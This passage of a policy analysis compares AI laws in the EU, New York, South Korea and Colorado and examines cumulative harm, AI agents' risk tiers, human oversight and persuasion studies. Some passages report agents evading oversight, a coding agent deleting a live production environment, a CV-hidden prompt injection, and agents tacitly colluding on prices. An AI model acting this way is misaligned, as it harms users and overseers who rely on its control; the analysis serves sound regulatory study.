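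New York's text closes one loophole by counting the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later modifications as well as the original training run. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model. The text does not mention the computation used for a larger "teacher" model, so only a distilled model's own computation would probably count.

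Better training methods will make the problem worse. Suppose that each year developers need only a fifth as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability. A model that takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 3 × 10^25 in 2027 and 6 × 10^24 in 2028, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission could still designate that model for its capabilities or impact.

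The exact training-compute threshold hardly matters for cumulative harm. How dependent people become on a companion app has more to do with its design and how long they use it than with how much computation went into training. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover more developers, but the definition would still require a single incident.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines the two approaches. Like the EU, it lists sensitive uses, which it calls "high-impact AI", including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring and loan decisions. A company that offers AI for these uses must manage its risks, be able to explain the AI's results as far as technically possible, and provide human oversight. Developers of very large systems have a separate duty to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The government's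 enforcement decree sets the threshold for this duty at 10^26 operations, alongside other criteria.

The second duty has no "single incident" condition, so a developer could reasonably include harm that builds up slowly. But nothing requires the developer to combine the effects of its system with those of other companies' systems. The Act also encourages operators of high-impact AI to assess the effect on people's basic rights, but each operator assesses only its own product. Companies have little financial reason to read their duties broadly, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and the government promised at least a year without fines after the law took effect.

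### Colorado

Colorado abandoned an AI law close to the EU model before it took effect. The 2024 AI Act regulated "high-risk" systems, and the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

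The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that uses personal data and computation to help make a "consequential decision" about someone in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The law applies however advanced the technology is, so a simple scoring formula from the 1990s could count. This makes the law more technology-neutral than the AI Act.

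It excludes advertising, search, product recommendations and content moderation. A general chatbot is also exempt if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. The Council of the EU proposed a similar exemption for general-purpose models in 2022.

A company must tell people when it uses such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable".

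These are individual rights, but one of them could help reveal when several companies use the same model. On request, the company must give the name of the tool, its version and its developer, as far as the developer has supplied this information. An applicant rejected by five employers could ask all five and discover that they use the same product. A union or a newspaper could collect the answers given to a few hundred applicants and work out which employers use which tools. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation but does not clearly require a company to name its supplier.

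Human review could also reduce the harm itself. Suppose each employer's reviewer overturns one rejection in five, and the reviewers decide independently. An applicant who asks for review at all five employers then has this chance of at least one interview:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Without review, the chance is zero. But most applicants will probably not ask five times, and the employers may find that reviewing every rejected application is not commercially reasonable.

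Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving a company 60 days to correct the violation. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the attorney general plans to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber considers that promise too vague and asks for at least a year's delay.

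A lawsuit by xAI could also postpone the law, but as of 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected it to take effect on 1 January 2027. California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day and cover only tools that substantially replace human judgement. They let people opt out in some cases, but an employer need not offer an opt-out if it uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Five employers that shared an accurate, unbiased model and used it solely for this purpose would all qualify for that exception.

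### Counting projects together

Environmental law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Suppose a river can absorb 10 tonnes of nitrogen a year and four farms already discharge 2.4 tonnes each. A fifth farm of the same size looks harmless by itself, but it would bring the total to 12 tonnes.

The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment, first adopted in 1985, now covers the combined effects of projects at two points. Some large projects, such as motorways, always need an assessment. For many smaller ones, national authorities decide whether one is needed, and their criteria include the project's combined impact with other existing or approved projects. If an assessment is needed, the developer's report must also cover these combined effects. The public can comment, and the authority must take the results into account before it gives permission.

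Thresholds can defeat the purpose of requiring assessments, as the Court of Justice found in 1999 in a case against Ireland. Ireland required an environmental assessment for peat extraction only if the project covered at least 50 hectares. No peat project had ever been assessed, although small-scale extraction had become mechanised and was steadily destroying valuable bogs. The Court held that a country may not set thresholds that exempt projects likely to have significant combined effects. A computation threshold for AI models, or a list of uses that leaves out companionship, can also exempt models or uses whose combined effects are significant.

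An AI version of environmental law would need several things that environmental regulators can take for granted, starting with a boundary. A river basin's edges can be found on a map, but someone would have to decide whether the relevant labour market is all of retail or only cashiers in one city.

Dealing with cumulative harm would also require a record of the AI systems already in use. Authorities know where factories are because factories need permits, but most AI systems do not need one. The AI Act's database of high-risk systems will not provide this record, because private employers do not have to register which tools they use.

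Then someone would have to agree on a measure that allows for interaction. Nitrogen can simply be added up, but exclusion from jobs cannot. If the five employers begin with separate tools and switch to the same model one after another, the effect grows as follows:

| Employers using the shared model | Applicants whom all five reject | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | – |
| 2 | 63 | 31 |
| 3 | 125 | 63 |
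| 4 | 250 | 125 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 |

The fifth contract does eight times as much damage as the second, even though both employers use the same product in the same way. An authority that judged each contract against those already in place might approve the first three and refuse the last two. This would protect applicants but seems unfair to the fourth and fifth employers, who did the same thing as the first three. Environmental law has the same difficulty with the fifth farm.

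Models also change far more often than farms, so an assessment could be out of date within months. And the directive mainly regulates procedure, so an authority that has properly considered the combined effects can often still approve the project. Even so, a limited version seems practical. Banks and some public bodies will have to send assessments under Article 27 to a national authority. Lawmakers could require these organisations to name the model they use, and require the authority to compare the results.

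### What labour, competition and liability law can do

Labour law can add up small harms within one company. Under the EU's directive on collective redundancies, an employer with 300 or more workers must consult their representatives before dismissing 30 of them within 30 days, even if each dismissal would be lawful. But if 1,000 employers each dismiss five people after installing the same software, the duty may never arise, although 5,000 people lose their jobs. It also doesn't arise when an employer only stops hiring, because nobody is dismissed. Works councils in some countries can negotiate how new software is introduced, but this helps existing staff more than rejected applicants.

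Competition law goes further, because it can consider the combined effect of separate companies' conduct. In *Delimitis* (1991), the Court of Justice considered contracts that required German pubs to buy their beer from one brewery. One such contract hardly affects the market, but thousands can shut out new breweries. The Court therefore first examined the combined effect of all similar contracts, and then whether the brewery contributed significantly to it. This method would suit the case of the five employers well, because it gives a regulator a way to find joint harm and a reason to leave minor contributors alone.

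However, competition law is meant to protect competition. If the vendor of the screening model won its customers with a better product, and the employers chose it independently, there may be nothing to prohibit. A competition authority could act if the vendor abused a dominant position or the employers coordinated their hiring through the software, but it has no general power to act merely because the same people keep being rejected.

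Liability law compensates people after they suffer harm, and the prospect of paying can make companies more careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. It covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a user who became ill after using a companion app for two years could bring a claim. If the technology makes defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume either one once the claimant shows it is likely. But the directive doesn't cover lost wages from a job that an applicant never got, or a general decline in public trust.

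Collective lawsuits are most useful for aggregate harm. If a pricing tool unlawfully overcharges ten million customers by two euros each, no customer will sue over that amount, but a consumer organisation can try to recover the €20 million under the EU's rules on representative actions. Cumulative harm from several products is harder to litigate because the claimants have to show which company caused which harm.

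### Nobody's duty

The obvious reply is that when a harm is left to several laws, no institution may be responsible for it. For example, many adults could slowly become dependent on a companion app without being manipulated or developing a diagnosable illness. The employment regulator would have no reason to act, and the competition authority would find a market with plenty of rivals. A court would have no claimant with a recognised injury, and the DSA does not cover the app. Each institution could correctly conclude that the problem lies outside its powers. The case of the five employers is similar, even though three of these bodies deal with some aspect of hiring.

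Defenders of the division of labour can answer that once lawmakers see a gap, they can fill it with a law that fits the problem. Colorado's example supports them to some extent. In 2026, alongside its law on automated decisions, the state passed a separate one on conversational AI services, and Crenshaw's comments concern draft rules for both. With such a specific law, lawmakers can set duties for chatbots without first deciding whether the risks are systemic. But somebody has to notice a harm before a legislature can act on it, and existing regulators are least likely to notice slow harm spread over many products.

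Ebers worries about the opposite problem, in which several authorities pursue the same company over the same system, with duplicate procedures and perhaps double fines. He notes that the AI Act has no specific mechanism to coordinate its authorities with those under other EU laws, and suggests that the Commission's guidelines could name a lead authority where responsibilities overlap. A lead authority would also help where no authority is responsible. For hiring, it could collect the names of the tools that employers use, calculate how many applicants all of them reject, and pass the result to whichever regulator has the power to act. Guidelines can interpret existing law but cannot create new powers, so imposing this duty would require legislation.

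## Whether AI agents fit the risk tiers

A CV-ranking tool has one main use, so its tier and provider are fairly easy to identify. An AI agent may book a train, rank job applicants and negotiate with a supplier on the same day, using the same software and underlying model. Supporters of the AI Act think its existing categories can handle such a product, while critics think agents expose the weakness of classifying systems by intended purpose.

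### Do agents need their own category?

The European Commission argues in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and that its interface makes it an AI system, so the rules for both models and systems apply. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, took a similar position in April 2026. (A general-purpose AI system is one that builds on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes.) The Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary".

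Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, think lawmakers left agents undefined on purpose, so that the Act would not need a new definition for each new design. In their view, agents' autonomy and use of tools increase risks that the Act already recognises, and an agent's risk tier depends on the field it works in, what it does there and whose rights it affects. Smith, in a summary also called *AI Agents Under EU Law*, compares an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that screens CVs. The two may have nearly the same design, but only the CV-screening agent is high-risk. A special tier for agents would treat them alike, which seems a good reason not to create one.

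Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are AI systems under the Act. They doubt that the Act's duties make sense for agents, because it assumes that a product has clear boundaries when it reaches the market, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the parties have distinct roles. But a customer can connect an agent to new tools, its behaviour may change as it stores memories, and a single instruction may change its purpose.

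Classification was difficult even before agents became common. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 appliedAI Initiative study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The study predates the final Act, so the figure may be lower now. Gardhouse and colleagues add that it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's staff on the job falls under "vocational training". In another of their examples, a legal agent that analyses leases might move into the high-risk tier when one of the leases ends up in court.

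### Booking a trip

Suppose a software firm builds an office agent on an AI lab's general-purpose model and sells it to a supermarket chain. The chain first asks the agent to book a manager's trip to Lyon. The agent compares trains, pays with the company card and emails the hotel about the manager's late arrival.

Travel is not on the Annex III list, so at first sight only transparency duties apply to the agent. Smith thinks these duties are owed to everyone the agent's actions affect, including the hotel clerk who reads the email.

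But the tier depends on how the software firm describes its product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently rule those uses out. An agent that the firm advertises for "any office task" would be high-risk even if the chain used it only to book trains. Forbidding its use in hiring in the terms of service would not change that classification if the firm's advertisements showed the agent choosing candidates.

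This is stricter than the Council's 2022 position, which let providers avoid the high-risk duties through their usage policies. Taken literally, it would also put a general chatbot in the high-risk tier unless its provider clearly excluded every listed use. Most providers will probably write such exclusions, since that costs much less than complying with the duties.

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission had apparently not adopted one by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

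At this stage, the laboratory must give the software firm enough information for a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Gardhouse and colleagues think this duty is too vague. A laboratory could report only that its model performs well on a broad range of tasks and add some general warnings, and the software firm would have few ways to demand more. If the model is in the systemic-risk class and the laboratory has signed the Code of Practice, the laboratory must also test how the model behaves when it has tools and works through a series of actions.

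### Ranking the applicants

Next, the chain gives the agent 1,000 applications for cashier jobs. The agent scores them, books interviews with the best applicants and writes to the others. Nannini and colleagues classify this kind of recruitment agent as high-risk, subject to the full set of duties.

The software firm might try to avoid this by dividing the agent into separate modules for extracting text from CVs, removing duplicates, calculating scores and sending emails. Paz expected companies to do this. The European Commission's draft deals with the problem fairly well by treating modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person in a high-risk use. The draft expressly applies this rule to agents that work through linked actions.

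Two other ways to avoid the tier look equally weak. Adding a person who approves the ranking does not change the tier, because the purpose is still recruitment. The firm also cannot describe ranking as a "narrow procedural task", an exception meant for work such as sorting applications by the school year a child is applying for. In any case, neither that exception nor the others like it apply to a system that profiles people, for instance by predicting how well they will work.

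The provider is harder to identify. If the software firm sells the agent for any office task, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system. But if the firm has clearly excluded hiring, the supermarket chain changes the agent's purpose by using it to rank applicants. Article 25 then makes the chain the provider, responsible for the risk management and technical documentation of software it did not write.

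| Task | Firm sells the agent for any office task | Firm clearly excludes hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a trip | High-risk system; firm is the provider | Transparency duties only |
| Ranking applicants | High-risk system; firm is the provider | High-risk system; chain becomes the provider |
| Negotiating with suppliers | High-risk system; firm is the provider | Transparency duties only, if people are involved |

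It is also unclear what counts as changing the purpose. A personnel department that connects the agent to its applicant database and writes scoring rules has surely changed it. A shop manager who pastes in ten CVs and asks which applicant looks best may also have changed it, with a single request. The Commission will have to address such cases in the separate guidelines it is preparing on Article 25.

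The Digital Omnibus changed the original provider's duties to the new one. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the original provider loses its provider status but must cooperate with the new provider. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, this means supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But the original provider has none of these duties if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one.

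A cautious software firm will include that statement in every contract. It can then stay out of the high-risk tier and owe the chain no help, while the chain has all the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. This is fair to a firm that gave a clear warning, and a chain that wants to automate hiring should buy a product meant for hiring. But agents make it so easy to move from a general use to a high-risk one that some customers will not notice they have done so.

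The laboratory's duty to assess risks may not cover biased ranking, which is not among the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. The laboratory could also argue that older models have the same bias. Gardhouse and colleagues point to a more promising duty, which requires model providers to give the firms that build on their models the information those firms need to comply with the Act. That information arguably includes some evidence on bias.

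### Negotiating with other agents

Finally, the chain tells the agent to buy a million litres of milk a month from three dairies, each of which has its own agent. Buying milk is not a listed use. If the software firm has excluded hiring, the agent is not high-risk and nobody has to check how it behaves in a negotiation.

If the firm sells the agent for all office tasks, including hiring, the whole system is high-risk. Article 15 then requires it to withstand errors that arise from its interaction with other systems, which on the natural reading include the dairies' agents. So whether the agent must be reliable when it buys milk depends on whether the firm also sells it for hiring, which is hard to justify.

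The draft's rule about modules does not solve this, because it covers linked components that together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The chain and the dairies share no such purpose, since the chain wants a low price and the dairies want a high one. In law, the four agents are separate systems, and none of their providers is responsible for the negotiation between them.

### Human oversight and the stop button

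Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while they use it. They must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure.

This works well for a tool that produces a ranking and then waits, but an agent may also act on the ranking. Suppose it sends one rejection every second, and the recruiter needs two minutes to notice that it has misread the dates on every CV. By the time she presses the button, 120 people have received a mistaken rejection. The chain can apologise and reconsider them, but some may already have accepted another job.

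Other actions are harder to undo. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. They object that Article 14 treats stopping an agent as simple. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has specified its triggers in advance, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state.

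One alternative is to require approval before every action. If the recruiter spends two minutes on each of 500 rejections, she will need almost 17 hours, and the agent will save the chain little work. If she spends five seconds on each, she will finish in 42 minutes but will probably approve nearly everything. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people who supervise AI may come to rubber-stamp its suggestions.

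As a compromise, Smith suggests that the agent ask for confirmation only before irreversible actions and, while it waits, continue with work that does not depend on them. The limits should also be outside the model. Telling an agent not to delete files is unreliable because the model may have learned in training to get around oversight, so it is safer to give the agent no way to delete them.

The office agent could, for example, place its 500 rejections in a queue that it has no power to release. The recruiter would read a sample, look at the borderline cases and send the batch. This would probably satisfy Article 14, which requires effective oversight but does not require a person to check every output. A queue would be less useful for the milk negotiation, where the dairies' agents may change their offers within seconds. The chain could still set a maximum price and require approval for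 the final contract.

Spain's data protection authority has issued similar guidance. In Smith's summary, an agent needs human oversight if it processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and takes actions that affect people. The office agent does all three when it reads strangers' CVs, consults personnel files and sends rejections. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the agent to rank that applicant first. Article 15 lists several kinds of attack that providers must guard against, but Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that it does not name this one.

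Gardhouse and colleagues see another gap between designing oversight and carrying it out. Providers must build oversight measures into a system or specify them for the deployer. Deployers must assign competent people, monitor the system and follow the instructions, but it is unclear whether they must set up complicated oversight arrangements. This criticism seems too pessimistic about simple measures. If the instructions require a deployer to review rejections before sending them, a deployer that doesn't is plainly ignoring them. The criticism is more convincing for measures such as continuous monitoring by specialists, which the deployer might have to organise and pay for itself.

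### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. This is simple enough for image-recognition software, because testers can compare its answers with labelled pictures. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast such software with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Testers can check whether the office agent booked the right train, but they have no reference answers for choosing the best cashier or setting a fair price for milk.

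Long tasks cause a further problem even when each action has a right answer. If an agent gets 99% of its actions right, its errors are independent and it never corrects one, its chance of completing *n* actions without a mistake is:

0.99^n

If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of finishing a task without a mistake is 90% for 10 actions, 61% for 50 and 13% for 200. A provider could therefore truthfully declare 99% accuracy for an agent that makes a mistake in most of its long tasks. Agents can often correct their own mistakes, so the real results may be much better. The share of whole tasks the agent completes acceptably, and the seriousness of its failures, would be more informative. Article 15 leaves room for such a measure, so a technical standard could require it.

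Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness suits agents better than accuracy does, because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions. But the Act mostly treats robustness as resistance to technical faults, which providers can achieve with backups and fail-safe plans. For systems that keep learning, the Act focuses on biased outputs that influence later decisions.

An agent can fail without any component breaking down. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to people who asked, and lost money. A backup system running the same model would presumably have made the same mistakes.

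### Changes that nobody can trace

Article 15 is hardest to apply when an agent's behaviour changes after testing. Suppose the office agent keeps notes on which applicants the chain's managers prefer. The managers often reject people with a long commute, and after six months the agent ranks applicants largely by distance, although nobody has changed the software or retrained the model. If the chain's shops are mainly in wealthy districts, the agent may now disadvantage people from poorer districts, even though it passed its bias test before release.

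Nannini and colleagues call this "runtime behavioural drift". Smith distinguishes three versions of it with different legal consequences:

- **Anticipated adaptation.** The agent chooses from a documented set of tools or uses information from earlier in a conversation. If the provider foresaw, tested and documented this, it is not a "substantial modification", the kind of change that calls for a new conformity assessment.
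- **Continuous learning.** The provider keeps updating the model after release. This may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it.
- **Emergent drift.** The agent develops new ways of using its tools, carries changed habits from one session to the next, or finds ways around oversight. The provider may not know that anything has changed.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable emergent drift cannot currently satisfy the AI Act. They reason that a provider must show that its system meets the requirements, and does so by testing how the system behaves at the time. If the behaviour later changes in ways the provider cannot detect or describe, the provider cannot show that the system still resembles the one it tested.

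The conclusion is sound, but it applies only to adaptive agents whose drift cannot be traced. If the provider saves the office agent's notes and can replay its decisions, it can discover that distance began to affect them in the fourth month. Smith recommends doing this, as well as restricting the agent's tools and automatically comparing its behaviour with the behaviour the provider originally tested. A provider could also delete the notes after each round of hiring, though this would make the agent less useful.

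Smith also describes this as the current legal position, but the high-risk duties for recruitment do not apply until December 2027. No recruitment agent can breach them before then.

Some agents may escape the high-risk requirements for longer because systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the final text of the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026), the exemption also covers later copies of the same type if the provider sold at least one before the deadline. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. It is much less clear that behaviour an agent learns from its own notes changes its design at all. An agent could therefore come to behave very differently from the product its provider first sold and still be exempt.

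### When agents interact

The discussion so far covers one agent and its users. For harm from several agents, Gardhouse and colleagues draw on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and others for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The report distinguishes three kinds of failure.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have compatible goals but interfere with each other. After a storm cancels the trains to Lyon, hundreds of companies' agents might each reserve seats on three flights until they can confirm one. The flights look full, so travellers are stranded while planes leave with empty seats.

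Conflict arises when agents with different goals act in ways that leave everyone worse off. The chain's agent might threaten to drop a dairy that refuses a discount, and the dairy's agent might threaten to stop deliveries. If both carry out their threats, the dairy pours away its milk and the shops have none to sell.

Agents collude when they cooperate at someone else's expense. Suppose the three dairies' agents each offer milk at 50 cents a litre, and whenever one cuts its price, the others match it within seconds. Undercutting gains nothing, so the agents stop doing it, and the price gradually rises to 54 cents. The chain, which buys a million litres a month, then pays an extra €40,000 each month. Nobody told the agents to fix prices, and a provider that tested its agent against rivals whose prices never changed would have found nothing wrong.

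Something similar has already happened with much simpler software. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research by Stephanie Assad and others, which found that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations raised margins at drivers' expense. Where two or three stations competed locally, margins rose only if all of them had adopted such software. An inspector who examined one station's software could therefore easily have missed the effect.

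Adding a supervising agent does not reliably prevent problems either. Anthropic repeated its vending machine experiment later in 2025 with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. Results in its own offices improved substantially, but at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This was a single trial with models that are now a year old, and people were deliberately trying to exploit the system, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. But it does show that the same system may perform very differently from one office to another.

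### Why no provider sees the whole

The Code of Practice addresses part of this problem by requiring signatories to consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI systems or fails to coordinate with them. But this requirement applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and the safeguards the Code lists for groups of agents are optional. Gardhouse and Oueslati observe that the Code gives no guidance on reducing risks that arise only between agents and does not make clear whether model providers are responsible for them.

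In the milk negotiation, the laboratory knows the model's weaknesses but not what the chain has asked the agent to do. The software firm knows its own agent but has never seen the dairies' agents. The chain knows it is paying 54 cents but may not know why. Reed and colleagues describe the same division of knowledge throughout the AI supply chain. Companies keep some risks confidential and do not know about others, and some risks appear only when separate technologies interact.

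The companies that supply an agent's tools have hardly any duties under the Act, even though these tools, which may include a payment service, a price database and a web browser, largely determine what the agent can do. Gardhouse and colleagues note that these suppliers usually count as neither model providers nor system providers. The Act leaves their cooperation mainly to contracts with the providers of high-risk systems, so it does little to secure their cooperation for an agent outside that tier.

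Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would keep the company that uses an agent primarily responsible and give developers and integrators a share that reflects their knowledge and control. This would work well if a hotel booking went wrong because the agent's developer had concealed a known fault. It would work less well if dairies' agents kept milk prices high, because each agent could do so only while the others did the same. As with the five employers, the parties' shares would not add up to a sensible total.

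A competition authority could examine all three dairies together. But under EU competition law, high prices generally count as collusion only if the companies coordinated in some way. Agents that merely observe and react to one another's prices may not meet that test.

### What standards and guidance could fix

Defenders of the Act can reply that these are early difficulties, which the technical standards still being drafted can resolve without a new law. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management already requires providers to account for a system's autonomy and adaptiveness. The Council's text also directs the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time.

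Even Gardhouse and Oueslati, who criticize the Act, begin with this remedy. They want the standards to explain how human oversight works for agents, how to manage data that an agent collects continuously, and how to measure accuracy in open-ended tasks. They also ask the AI Office for guidance on foreseeable uses of models in agents, loss of control, and harm from interactions between agents.

This reply is largely convincing for a single agent. The draft guidelines already deal with modules and with agents that providers sell for every purpose, without any change to the Act. A standard could require a queue for irreversible actions, success rates for whole tasks, and records detailed enough to reconstruct how an agent's behaviour has changed. Providers would then know which designs they cannot sell for high-risk uses, although these requirements would not make untraceable drift traceable.

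There are still reasons to doubt that the standards will be good enough. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the members of the standards body come largely from industry and that few academics or civil society groups take part. The draft accuracy standard describes how to measure accuracy but sets no minimum score. Nannini and colleagues quote an earlier report from The Future Society, where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, which predicted that the standards would "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

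Some of the gaps are in the law itself. Guidance cannot remove the exception that lets a software firm refuse to help a customer who has become a provider, because the exception is in the amended Article 25. A standard for high-risk systems cannot bind the supplier of a payment tool or apply to an agent that only buys milk. The Commission cannot add milk purchasing to Annex III, because new uses must belong to one of the eight existing areas.

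Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool information that companies already collect under the Act. This would help with recruitment agents, whose records could reveal overlaps like the one among the five employers. There might be nothing to pool for the milk negotiation, because the Act does not require anyone to keep records of an agent outside the high-risk tier.

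## What studies show about cumulative harm from AI use

A regulator can deal with cumulative harm only if somebody can measure it. The most reliable evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose who uses a given AI system, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Results are often reported in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ. By convention, an effect of 0.2 SD is small.

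### Persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, looked for influence that would not show up in any single conversation. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it normally for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

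Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation with one moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot would move support by about 1 percentage point and the open one by about 21. The 1-point estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Among 10 million voters, that range runs from 160,000 votes lost to 370,000 gained.

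One reason for the small effect is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the message, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create openings for it. But the people who did encounter it were barely persuaded either. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. Participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. These results are evidence against a cumulative effect, at least over eight weeks.

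The trial may overstate the danger because few Americans have firm views on basic income, so opinions on it should be easier to move than opinions on abortion. It may also understate the danger, because the chatbot was deliberately restrained and the researchers changed only its instructions, not its training. They also tested only one issue, and a company that tilted its answers slightly across all of politics might have more effect.

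In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared open persuasion by AI models, laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters in four experiments with 6,923 people. AI moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7.

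The models' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

Five to ten months later, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants about the same policies again:

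| Persuader | Shift straight after the conversation | Shift 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The human effect was no longer detectable, and the AI effect had mostly faded. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

These figures cannot simply be added up to estimate the effect of repeated conversations. If the AI effect faded at a constant rate over ten months, about 83% of it would survive each month. A person who had one such conversation a month would eventually shift by more than 70 points, which is absurd on a 100-point scale. The effects of repeated arguments must get smaller or fade faster, but neither experiment measured by how much.

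On this evidence, AI persuasion is mainly an aggregate harm, though it would become systemic if it decided a close election. It is also fairly easy to trace, because covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could regularly ask the chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers.

A provider could find much of this before release. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that some were clearly more persuasive than others. Such a test suits the Code of Practice's category of harmful manipulation, but it shows what happens once a persuasive conversation takes place. A provider would also need to know how often that happens. (If the provider itself gave the covert instruction,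 of course, it needs no test.)

### Loneliness and dependence

The evidence on loneliness is more worrying and more mixed. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. However, about 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship.

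A survey like this cannot show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Suppose 300 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and chatbots have no effect on loneliness. If 60% of the lonely teenagers and 20% of the others try a companion chatbot, 180 users will be lonely and 140 will not. The survey would find that 56% of users are lonely, against 18% of non-users, which could be mistaken for evidence that chatbots cause loneliness.

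PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that followed people in four countries for 12 months. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and chatbot use seemed to lead to more loneliness. However, more chatbot use did not lead to less social connection later. The researchers called their analysis exploratory.

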